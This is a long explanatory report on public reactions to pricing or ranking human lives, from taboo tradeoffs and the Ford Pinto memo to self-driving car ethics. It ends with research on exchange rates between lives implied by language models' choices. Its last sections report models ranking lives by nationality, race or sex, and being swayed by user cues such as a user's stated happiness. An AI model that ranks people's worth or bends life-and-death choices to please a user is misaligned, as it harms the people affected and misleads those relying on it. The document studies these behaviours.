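A more recent study of health policy, *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, also found that people differ. Respondents in two experiments chose between policies, and the study's statistical model included a penalty for any policy that traded a sacred value for an ordinary one. Only some groups of respondents chose as though that penalty existed.

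### Recasting a taboo tradeoff

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once someone redescribes it as routine (one ordinary good against another) or tragic (one sacred value against another). In Robert's dilemma, the equipment and doctors he could buy for $1 million would presumably save other patients, but the story doesn't mention those patients. If it had described three children whom the new equipment would save, the choice would have looked tragic.

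The main evidence concerns the sale of organs. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which people softened their opposition if they became convinced that sales would save lives, the poor would get help to buy organs, and nobody would have to sell one out of desperation. But according to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post on this research, about 60% of respondents still opposed markets in organs or babies after hearing that the poor would have vouchers, everyone would have a high guaranteed income, and every other method had failed.

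It is hard to say how much of the softening was due to rhetoric, because someone who learns that a policy would save lives may sensibly change her mind. Whether a tragic description is honest depends on where the money would go. A health service with a fixed budget can use one truthfully, since the money will treat other patients. A safety regulator usually can't, because companies and their customers bear the cost of its rules and may spend any savings on anything.

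The audience's expectations also matter. Chen (2017), in *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State*, summarizes another of Tetlock's findings about politicians who talk about tradeoffs. People came to view complex arguments about tradeoffs more favorably if they had first been thinking about thoughtful statesmen, and less favorably if they had been thinking about principled leaders.

### Later experiments

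Direct replications of the hospital experiment are hard to find. In the closest later work, people on average don't seem to turn against a government policy when they see the sums behind it.

Chen showed 1,004 people, recruited online in February 2017, a news story about a proposal to relax the rest rules for American truck drivers. In the story, a citizens' group worried about road safety and a driver said truckers should manage their own time. The story ended with a defense of the proposal that put both costs and benefits in dollars for some readers, and with a statement that the newspaper had asked for comment for others. The dollar argument did not reduce support for the proposal and may have increased it. Whether the argument came from Congress, a federal agency or an industry group made no clear difference.

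Chen suggests that earlier studies may have found more hostility because some did not quantify both sides of the tradeoff. Robert's story fits this description, since it gives the cost of saving Johnny but not the good the hospital could do with the money. Chen's experiment also favored the cost-benefit argument, because the readers who didn't see it saw no argument at all from the proposal's sponsor.

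*The Expressiveness of Regulatory Trade-Offs* (Chen, 2021) followed this with three experiments on cost-benefit reasons for rules that save lives, and again found no general hostility. In the last experiment, participants who were told that people expected them to uphold the sanctity of life did so. This suggests that people will defend life against a calculation if they think the situation calls for it, but that they don't usually think a regulation does.

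The pandemic prompted many studies in which people had to choose between lives and other goods:

- Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020), in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, had Dutch adults choose between ways of ending a lockdown. From the answers they could work out how much lasting harm to education the average citizen would accept to avoid one death.
- Belle and Cantarelli (2022), in *Your money, your life, or your freedom*, found that Italians cared more about avoiding a loss of income than about cutting deaths by the same percentage.
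- *Trading-off health safety, civil liberties, and unemployment based on communication strategies* asked people to vote on lifting restrictions. About 13% voted to lift them when they read about infections and 15% when they read about deaths in risk groups, but 25% did when they read about infections and unemployment.
- Filippin and Mantovani (2025), in *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs*, used choices between deaths and job losses to estimate moral preferences in Italy, Britain and the United States.

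These studies show that people can trade lives for ordinary goods when a researcher asks them to. The Italian result is less shocking than it sounds, since a 10% loss of income would hurt almost everyone, and a 10% cut in deaths would save a small part of the population. But all four studies asked people what they would choose, and none measured how people felt about an official who had made the same choice and published the exchange rate. People who accept a tradeoff in a questionnaire could still resent a minister who announces it.

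Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) go further in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, proposing that humans evolved a mental system for balancing moral values. On their account, our ancestors owed duties to many people at once and often did better by compromising than by fully honoring one duty and neglecting another. If they are right, treating a value as absolute is only one way people reason about morality, and Tetlock's stories may be especially good at eliciting it.

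### Whether the theory fits real controversies

The senior discount doesn't fit neatly into either of Tetlock's categories. It compared some people's lives with other people's, as a tragic tradeoff does, but the EPA stated the comparison in dollars, which made it look taboo. Putting a price on lives wasn't enough to cause the backlash, because the protesters wanted the agency to return to its usual method, which also priced lives. A tradeoff can also meet serious objections without a dollar figure, as the American plan to match kidneys by age did.

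Fiske's idea of equality matching explains more, because the Baltimore leaflet about "3/5 of a Person" was a complaint about unequal standing. In his theory, market pricing covers any comparison by ratio, so counting an old person as 0.63 of a young one would break the rule of equality whether or not the comparison was in dollars. If this is correct, the EPA couldn't have made the discount acceptable just by restating it as a weight on lives.

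The hospital experiment doesn't test this. The two boys were five and six years old and equally sick, so Robert could choose one without implying that the other mattered less. No participant read a version in which Robert passed over an 80-year-old because of her age.

Another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues comes closer, although it concerned race. They asked 330 participants to set the price of fire insurance for a homeowner in a high-risk district. Some then learned that most of the district's residents were Black, and had a chance to change their price. Of the racial liberals, 27 of 52 lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. The fire risk was the same, but participants now knew that using it meant charging a disadvantaged group more. The senior discount also applied a group average, the amount older people would pay for safety, to every older person.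 Many people may reject that kind of statistic even when it is accurate.

When the EPA stopped pricing lives in its 2026 turbine rule, critics accused it of valuing life at zero. This reaction is harder to explain, because if pricing lives is taboo, people should have been relieved. Fiske and Tetlock could answer that the accepted relationship had changed, and that after four decades people expected a regulator to count health in dollars. They may be right, but a theory that can explain both anger at a price and anger at the lack of one predicts very little until someone measures in advance which relationship people think applies.

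### What short stories leave out

Participants in these experiments read about a stranger and filled in rating scales. No experiment described here included a campaign, a slogan, a reply from the official or a suspicion that industry was behind the number. A protest needs people who care enough to attend and organizations to tell them when and where to go. In 2003, those organizations included environmental groups with their own reasons to fight the discount.

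Averages can also hide a furious minority. Suppose 95% of people don't mind a senior discount and 5% are furious. A survey would show no general hostility, and Chen's results would hold, but the United States would still have millions of furious people, far more than it takes to fill a hearing in Los Angeles. An official who wants to predict a backlash needs to know how strongly the angriest people feel and whether anyone is organizing them.

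In Chen's last experiment, a message about what others expected was enough to make participants defend the sanctity of life. This hints at what campaigners add to the backlash. A sticker or a senator's speech carries the same message to people who might otherwise have read the EPA's tables without strong feeling, if they read them at all.

### Is the anger a mistake?

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis think the anger does harm because it stops governments from spending money where it would save the most people. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* describes studies in which American regulations sometimes cost $100,000 or less for each life saved and sometimes tens or even hundreds of millions. At $100,000 a life, the $100 million spent to save one person under one rule could save a thousand. Chen also describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that regulators respect people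 by using prices taken from those people's own choices. If someone won't pay more than $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, a regulator who makes her pay more overrides her judgment about her own life.

The other view is that the anger protects something valuable. Chen cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that putting a price on things outside the market degrades them, and Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who hold that market values reveal little about the social values at stake in health and the environment. A norm against pricing people may also protect those who would be priced lowest. Sick children and poor or old patients benefit when hospital directors find certain offers unthinkable.

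Participants in the hospital experiment were angrier at Robert when he hesitated before saving Johnny than when he saved him at once, although Johnny lived in both cases. Such a reaction is a poor guide to which policy is best, because it responds to the thinking and not to the result. It is more reasonable as a judgment of Robert. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants thought the decision had been close and worried that he might choose the money next time.

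That worry makes more sense for a hospital director with one child in front of him than for a regulator. Robert can simply save Johnny, but a regulator's decisions imply a price whether or not anyone states it. Much of the anger at pricing statistical lives therefore seems mistaken, if it rests on the belief that an agency could avoid the tradeoff by not writing it down. Anger at ranking people is different, because an agency can refuse to count an old person for less, as the EPA did before 2002 and again after 2003. People who insist on this may understand that it could save fewer years of life.

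The research on organ sales suggests that many people would still object if they were better informed. Most respondents stayed opposed even when the researchers' story ruled out poverty, desperation and every alternative to sales. Some probably didn't believe the story, which would be sensible, since real markets offer no such guarantees. Those who did believe it were saying that they would keep the norm against sales even if patients died on the waiting list because of it.

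## How people judge companies and machines that weigh lives

The officials in Tetlock's stories and at the EPA's hearings were supposed to serve the public. An AI developer is a company with owners and customers, and a machine would carry out the company's rule about whose life comes first. Much of the evidence on how people judge such companies and machines comes from cars. Carmakers have always had to decide how much safety is worth paying for, and lately people have also asked them whom a driverless car would protect.

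### What the Ford Pinto memo calculated

In the usual story, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths in its Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, would be cheaper than making an $11 fix to each car. Even scholars repeat this story. MacCoun writes in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Ford decided against the $11 change on the basis of a benefit-cost analysis.

The actual memo was about something else. Mother Jones (1977) printed its main table, which weighs the costs and benefits of a federal test for fuel leaks when a vehicle rolls over:

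| | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Changes to cars | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Changes to light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| All costs | | | $137.5 million |

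Ford's safety staff prepared the memo in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, to argue against stricter rules on fuel systems. The 12.5 million vehicles were the American sales of all manufacturers, and Ford built far fewer Pintos than that. The $200,000 came from the regulator's estimate of what a death cost society, so it wasn't a forecast of what Ford would pay in court.

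The best-known Pinto crash was also not a rollover. Gavin recounts that in 1972 a Ford Galaxie hit a stalled Pinto from behind, killing the Pinto's driver and severely burning 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. The memo was written the following year, so it can't explain how Ford designed the car.

None of this excuses the Pinto's design, which is a separate matter. The memo also deserves criticism, because its conclusion depended on a low value for a life. If the memo's other numbers are right, the rule was worth its cost at any value above about $690,000 per death, or roughly $4.8 million in 2022 dollars. American wage studies give an average of $12 million, so an analyst using today's methods would have supported the rule that Ford opposed.

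But the public remembered an industry-wide average as the price Ford had put on the particular victims they had read about. The same could happen to an AI developer's table comparing general policies if a reporter finds a patient who lost out under one of them.

### Juries and companies that do the sums

Jurors sometimes punish a company simply for weighing safety against cost. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. General Motors had compared the risk of burns with the cost of changing the design. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested this reaction on almost 500 people eligible for jury service.

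*Corporate Risk Analysis* describes an experiment in which each participant read about a car accident and decided whether the manufacturer should pay punitive damages, and how much. In some versions the company had analyzed the risk before deciding against a safety improvement, and in others it hadn't. Companies that had done an analysis were more likely to face punitive damages, even if the analysis was sound. The penalty was also higher when a company followed government practice and used a higher value of life.

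Viscusi attributes the last result to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand. Suppose a juror has no idea what sum would hurt a carmaker, and learns that the company valued a life at $3 million. An award of $3 million may then seem like the least it should pay. This gives companies a perverse incentive to value lives less, because a company that sets a high value will fix more defects but pay more in damages for those it leaves unfixed.

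These results seem to conflict with Chen's trucking experiment, in which readers were not generally hostile to a cost-benefit argument, even when an industry group made it. The most likely reason is that Chen's readers were judging a proposal, while Viscusi's were judging a case in which someone had already been hurt. If so, being a company matters less than being in court after an injury. A developer could publish a tradeoff, meet only mild interest, and face anger years later when a lawyer cites it in court.

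Laboratory versions of trials leave out witnesses and deliberation, among other things. In other mock-jury research, deliberation made awards larger and more erratic, so experiments without it may understate the problem. In two further experiments that Viscusi (2002) reports in *Punitive Damages*, awards depended on how the trial presented the company's analysis, and jurors did not follow instructions meant to produce efficient awards. Others doubt that such research justifies taking power away from juries. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticized the case for change that Viscusi and a colleague had based on related experiments.

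Viscusi has proposed that companies use the government's value of a statistical life (VSL) in their safety decisions, and that the law protect their analyses. Without protection, a company has good reason not to record how it weighed money against lives, and it may then make the decision less carefully. But the official value can be too low. Ford's memo used the regulator's value, so a similar rule in 1973 might have protected an analysis that priced lives far too low. An AI developer that followed the usual American VSL would count every life equally, regardless of age.

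### The Mercedes that would save its driver

In October 2016, Car and Driver reported that future self-driving Mercedes cars would put their occupants first. Christoph von Hugo, who managed the company's driver assistance and safety systems, told the magazine that if a car could definitely save one person, it should "save the one in the car."

Fortune (2016) explained that his reasoning was about certainty, because a car has more control over what happens to its occupants than over how a chaotic crash will end for everyone else. He didn't say that an occupant's life was worth more, but many people took his remarks as a luxury carmaker's promise to run over pedestrians to protect its customers.

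The company soon disowned the remark. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces a statement from Daimler, which then owned Mercedes. Daimler said that the magazine had misquoted the company, that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that choosing one person over another was illegal in Germany. It said it would focus on keeping its cars out of such situations, and would follow the law and "what is deemed to be socially acceptable".

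Jalopnik thought Mercedes had no good answer, because promising to protect the occupants sounds monstrous, especially from a luxury brand, and promising to protect pedestrians means telling buyers that their own car might kill them. Fortune mentions research in which most people approved of cars that save as many lives as possible, but wouldn't buy one that might sacrifice them to do it. The EPA never had this problem, because its air pollution rules don't depend on people choosing to buy them.

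Daimler's answer was still incomplete, because a car that always brakes in a straight line favors somebody in each crash, even if its programmers never compared two lives. Daimler committed in its statement to not choosing based on people's worth, which is easier to defend than a claim that its cars would make no choice.

### Germany's rule against ranking people

Daimler could soon cite an official rule. In June 2017, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, published 20 rules. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the commission, and its members included a Catholic bishop, Volkswagen's head of research and a member of Daimler's management board.

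Rule 9 forbids cars from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. But under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The commission reconciled these by asking what people would want before anyone knew who would be in the crash. A program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest of all road users, including those it later fails to save. The commission compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. A program that favored the young would fail this test, because it would lower their risk more than anyone else's.

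The members held that a car must never sacrifice one person to save several others. They could not agree on what it should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them. They thought it might be reasonable to lose as few lives as possible in such cases, but asked for more research.

All the patients in Plans A and B will die without treatment, so they are in that unresolved position. Rule 9 would stop the agent from preferring the three 30-year-olds because of their age, and presumably from counting the years each patient has left, which depend heavily on age. The commission's tentative view about numbers would then favor the eight 80-year-olds.

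Germany later made part of Rule 9 binding. The government's bill on autonomous driving, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), required each car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and barred it from weighting lives by personal features when it can't avoid endangering one or another. Parliament adopted the bill in May 2021, and the amendments in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) did not change that clause. The clause doesn't specify whether a car may consider how many people it would hit.

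The law applies to driverless cars in areas that the authorities have approved. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by parliament's research service, found in May that neither these cars nor less advanced ones, which sometimes hand control back to a driver, had reached German roads in significant numbers. Mercedes and BMW had just announced that they would stop offering the less advanced systems because they cost too much and few customers wanted them. The rule has lasted five years, but nobody knows how Germans would react if a car obeyed it and killed a child.

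### What the Moral Machine measured

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) predict in *The Moral Machine experiment* that the reaction would be fierce. Their website showed visitors pairs of unavoidable crashes and asked which one a self-driving car should choose. The crashes varied in nine features, including the victims' age, sex, number and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. By the time the paper was published, people in 233 countries and territories had made almost 40 million decisions.

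Age had one of the strongest effects. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, which means people choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. The preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in Latin America and places with French influence. Awad and colleagues noted that this preference clashes with Germany's Rule 9 and warned policymakers to expect a "strong backlash" when a car sacrifices children.

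The visitors chose to take part, so they aren't representative of their countries. In the scenarios, the car also knew everyone's age and exactly who would die. But the most serious objection is that the question gave people no way to say that age shouldn't count.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave 2,352 people in the United States and Britain a simpler version of the Moral Machine survey. Some had to choose which group to save, and their answers matched the original results. Others could also say that the car should treat both groups equally, an option the original survey lacked, and most did. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. For children and elderly people, about 80% chose equal treatment.

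Forced choice can produce this pattern without anyone contradicting themselves. Suppose 20 of 100 people think children should come first and 80 think age should not count. If the 80 have to choose, they may all pick the child because of a slight preference. The forced-choice survey then shows 100% support for saving children, while a survey that lets people say age should not count shows 80% support for ignoring it. The forced-choice survey measures which way people lean, but not whether they want a machine to act on that preference. The same doubt applies to language models, which researchers have also tested with forced choices.

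Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied that Bigman and Gray had made equality too attractive. Only the two unequal options mentioned killing someone. The equal one could have said, just as accurately, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans, telling them that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, although it remained the majority view on most of them. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that used them.

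After making 13 decisions, visitors to Awad and colleagues' Moral Machine could use sliders to set how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The answers of 585,531 people still favored the young, but the preference they had shown on social status disappeared, and the most common answer there was equality. This is useful evidence that the age preference isn't just a product of forced choice. However, the sliders started near each visitor's earlier answers, and the respondents were the same self-selected people who had just made 13 forced choices.

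The size of the majority for equality is therefore uncertain. Treating a child and a pensioner equally also doesn't determine which way the car should steer. Bigman and Gray suggest relying on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. Many people may well support such a rule and still be furious when a car following it kills a child, because they would then be judging a death rather than a policy.

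### Trust in machines that reason by consequences

Some people may object to a machine making these decisions, whatever rule it follows. Bigman and Gray's earlier research found that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, apparently because they think machines lack inner experience. People also expect machines to add up consequences coldly, so a rule like "save the most life-years" would seem to confirm the stereotype.

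*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments on how people judge human and AI moral advisers, with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read two dilemmas and saw an adviser's answer to each. Some participants had human advisers and others had AI ones. In some dilemmas, killing someone was the means of saving others, as when people hiding from soldiers could smother a crying baby to avoid being found. In others, the death was a side effect, as when redirecting poisonous gas would save several patients but kill one person in another room. One adviser recommended the killing because it would bring better consequences overall, and the other rejected it, saying that killing is wrong even when it does good.

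People trusted the AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AIs again, and put more blame on anyone who followed the AIs' advice. The difference was modest, with a standardized size of 0.32 in the side-effect dilemmas and 0.14 in the others, after adjusting for whether participants agreed with the advice. Even people who agreed with an AI tended to think it had been lucky, and expected to agree with it less in future.

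Participants also had less trust in advisers who reasoned from consequences, even after the same adjustment. This held in the side-effect dilemmas too, where 70% of participants would themselves have sacrificed the one person. The first experiment did not clearly show that this reasoning reduced trust in an AI more than in a human. However, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people preferred human advisers especially strongly when the advice was based on consequences.

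Despite their distrust, participants in the 12-country study tended to move their own judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties. A developer can't assume that users who say they distrust a model will discount its advice about whose life matters more.

These dilemmas are harsher than most choices an AI agent would face. They involve killing someone who would otherwise be safe in order to save others, which neither Plan A nor Plan B does. Myers and Everett describe an earlier study of a self-driving car in which people trusted decision-makers more if they sacrificed one person as a side effect of saving several. So advice to save the larger group of patients may reduce trust in a model only slightly. The effect of advice to save the younger group is harder to predict, because none of these studies varied the victims' ages.

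People may also give a machine less credit for hesitating. Everett and colleagues found in 2016 that people distrusted a consequence-based adviser less if he said the judgment had been very difficult, much as participants forgave Robert when he agonized over two boys. A model that answers in seconds doesn't appear to have struggled, and a claim that it did may seem insincere to people who think machines feel nothing.

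### Whether a developer would fare worse than an agency

No experiment described here compares how people judge an AI developer and a government agency that publish the same tradeoff, so any prediction has to rest on these related cases.

The profit motive would probably make a backlash worse, mainly when a rule favors people who pay. Von Hugo's remark was damaging because Mercedes would be protecting its own customers. A developer doesn't obviously gain by favoring 30-year-olds over 80-year-olds, or the reverse. It would look much worse if a hospital that paid for a better model got its patients treated first. But an organization can draw suspicion without a commercial motive, as the EPA did when critics accused it of serving polluters.

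Scale increases the risk of backlash because one specification can guide a model in many countries at once. "The Moral Machine experiment" found that countries differ in how strongly they favor the young, so an age rule that seems mild in Brazil could offend people in Japan. An American agency faces disagreement too, but only among Americans. Scale also means more cases, so the rule will eventually produce a victim whom the public can identify.

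A developer also has no electoral mandate. Elected politicians appoint the people who run an agency, and a law defines its task, so the agency can claim to act for the public. When Daimler was in trouble, it appealed to German law and social acceptance, and the ethics commission later gave carmakers a rule they hadn't simply written for themselves. AI developers have nothing comparable for choices between patients. But opponents of the senior discount could use public hearings, senators and the threat of an election. A company's critics have fewer such channels, which might keep a protest smaller without making people less angry.

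Customers' freedom to leave has mixed effects. Someone who dislikes a developer's rule can switch to another model more easily than someone who dislikes an EPA rule can move to another country, so customers may feel less need to protest. But the threat of losing sales also gives a company a reason to retreat quickly, as Daimler did over a remark in an interview. The customers who can switch are also not always the people whose lives are at stake. If a hospital uses an AI agent to distribute a scarce drug, the hospital is the customer, and the patients cannot choose another model, just as pedestrians cannot choose which cars they encounter.

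## What AI models do when asked to compare lives

Even if a developer's specification doesn't cover whose life comes first, its model will usually pick someone when a question forces it to. Researchers have collected thousands of these answers and used them to calculate exchange rates, meaning the number of lives in one group that a model's choices imply are equal to one life in another. Some of the published rates are shocking and caused a public row in late 2025.

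### From paired choices to an exchange rate

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the method. They gave a model two outcomes, labeled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, because some models keep picking the same letter whatever it stands for.

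From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a score that is higher the more often the model picks that outcome over others. Each score has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the two variances add to 1, a gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%.

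Where the outcomes were different numbers of people from one group, the researchers fitted a curve to that group's scores:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

In this formula, *b* is the utility of saving one person from the group, and *a* is how quickly utility rises with the number saved. The exchange rate compares how many people from each of two groups must be saved for saving them to have equal utility.

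Suppose a model's choices give curves of ln(N) + 1.0 for 30-year-olds and ln(N) + 0.3 for 80-year-olds. Saving one 30-year-old scores 1.0. Saving two 80-year-olds scores about the same, because ln(2) is about 0.7, so about two older lives equal one younger life. In the earlier example, the eight 80-year-olds in Plan A score 2.38 and the three 30-year-olds in Plan B score 2.10. If the variances sum to 1, the model will choose Plan A about 61% of the time.

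Now suppose another model is less sensitive to the number of people saved, so that *a* is 0.25 instead of 1. Given one 30-year-old and one 80-year-old, both models choose the younger person 76% of the time. But the less sensitive model has an exchange rate of e^(0.7/0.25), or about 16 older lives for one younger life, and it will usually choose Plan B. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a moderate preference between groups combined with low sensitivity to how many people survive. Both are faults in a model that distributes medicine, and the exchange rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

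### GPT-4o's ranking of countries

When Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, its choices treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life and about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. Nigerian lives ranked highest among 11 nationalities, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American lives.

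OpenAI presumably never wrote such a ranking. The researchers suspect that training data shapes these values, because different companies' models made more similar choices as they became more capable. They add that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly, but they think the pattern of its choices reveals that preference.

Their main argument for this view is that the choices are coherent. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that larger models contradicted themselves less. The largest chose x over y, y over z and z over x in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled. This is good evidence that the answers aren't random. But a model could be consistent for an uninteresting reason, such as the tone in which its training texts mention each country.

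### Newer models

In October 2025 Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer, repeated the experiment on newer models and new categories of people, mostly by asking whom to save from terminal illness. Most of the models put a much lower value on white lives than on others:

| Model | White lives equal to one Black life | White lives equal to one South Asian life |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 18 |
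| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | about 1 | about 1 |

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's models treated most groups almost equally, with a few exceptions, including white people. The Claude models varied more in how they treated all the groups. All the models favored women over men, by as much as 4.35 to 1 in GPT-5 Mini. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to equality on race and sex. Arctotherium believed xAI had intended this and urged other developers to decide on their models' values and publish them.

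The results on immigration raise a doubt about all the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other category of immigrant and "illegal aliens" below almost everyone, although the two phrases describe the same people. Haiku can't have a single exchange rate for them, so the method is at least partly picking up the connotation of the words.

### The public reaction

On October 24, the online publication Pirate Wires ran the findings under the headline "AI: White Lives Don't Matter". It then published articles on political affiliation and sexual orientation and, in December, Arctotherium's comparison of Palestinian and Israeli lives. The series covered divisive group identities rather than age.

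The findings lost some accuracy as they spread. Statement's Slovak article *Are AI models racist* reported that "other systems" shared GPT-4o's ranking of countries, although Arctotherium had found large differences between models.

The hosts of All-In, a technology podcast, raised the research with David Sacks, an investor who was then advising President Trump on AI. According to Rude Vulture's *David Sacks Discusses ‘Woke AI’ That Devalues White Men by Default*, Sacks wanted to check the method before drawing final conclusions, but he blamed the results on biased training data, the politics of technology workers and diversity programs. He also criticized a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said "basically requires DEI". Rude Vulture doesn't report any government action in response to the exchange rates.

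The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made the clearest connection to policy in *AI Transparency*, a brief in which it asks Congress to make the largest developers publish specifications. As evidence of bias, the brief cites a ratio of about 20 to 1 between Nigerian and American lives, the same ratio that Arctotherium had highlighted for GPT-4o. It doesn't name the model or mention any criticism of the method.

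Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have replied publicly about the exchange rates. The Trump administration issued an order against "woke" AI in government in July 2025, and OpenAI published research on political bias in GPT-5 on October 9, as Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported. Both came before the Pirate Wires article, so neither was a response to it. In November Anthropic released a test of political even-handedness, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and GPT-5 scored 89%, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The test covers political questions, so a model could do well on it while still ranking lives.

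The subject remained useful to competitors. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" and accused Claude of hating white and Asian people. In *Your AI Hates Whites, Asians, & Chinese*, Kanchwala (2026) doesn't connect this attack to the exchange rates.

### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o had ranked countries because it had no way to decline. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, and whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from the other. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle every time. When they removed the middle option, a hierarchy of countries appeared again.

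People answered similarly in Bigman and Gray's survey about self-driving cars, so GPT-4o's ranking may show only which way it leans when it has to choose.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that indifferent models tend to pick the same letter even when the options are swapped, so averaging over both orders produces an even split. The method therefore gives a model some way to show indifference, yet GPT-4o's answers still produced a ranking. However, a model that treats two lives as equal and has to choose may do so based on any faint association.

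"No preference" is also weak evidence that GPT-4o would treat people equally. The model may have learned that this is the acceptable reply. Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life, so they didn't test whether GPT-4o would save two Americans rather than one Nigerian, which it should always do if it values them equally. An agent with one dose and two patients also can't act on "no preference" unless it is allowed to hold a lottery or pass the decision to someone else.

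### Rewording the question

The original prompt was a question about which of two states of the world the model would prefer. It might compare saving 600 Christians from terminal illness with saving 500 Muslims, without stating what would happen to the other group. A model could take this as a question about which news is better rather than whom to rescue.

A later rerun of the published code tested a wording that spelled out who would die under each option. GPT-4o's choices treated 6.2 American lives as equal to one Japanese life under the original wording, but only 1.7 under the new one. The rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Nigerians still ranked above Japanese people, and Japanese people above Americans, but the differences were much smaller.

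The original paper's first author replied that the team meant to compare states of the world, and that a new wording implies different states. The author also said that the rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. This is a fair defense of the method, but it undermines the headlines, because most readers thought the rates showed whom a model would save.

Mazeika and colleagues had tested other changes and found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options, or placed the questions inside a long software task. But the paper's example outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and scores across such a wide range can stay closely correlated while the exchange rate between lives of two nationalities changes severalfold.

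### Nudging models toward the young or the old

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba which of two groups to save. Each group had one to ten people, and the groups differed by age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality (American or Nigerian). The researchers then added a cue favoring one group and, in a separate run, the same cue favoring the other. The cues included a user's statement that a choice would make them happy, a cited survey, and three examples of earlier choices.

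Adding a cue caused an average change of 15 percentage points in how often a model chose a group. Repeating the original questions without a cue caused a change of only 1.1 points, so chance explains little of the effect.

In this task, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went in the opposite direction from the cue. In one comparison, DeepSeek's model with reasoning turned on normally saved six old people rather than five young ones. It saved the young in five of eight attempts after a cue favoring the young, and in six of eight after a cue favoring the old.

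Eight attempts are too few to measure a rate precisely, and this comparison is weak evidence about how DeepSeek's model would choose between Plans A and B. Choosing six old people over five young ones implies only that the model values an old life at more than five-sixths (about 0.83) of a young one. Plan A is the better choice at any value above 0.375, so the model might choose it with or without the cue.

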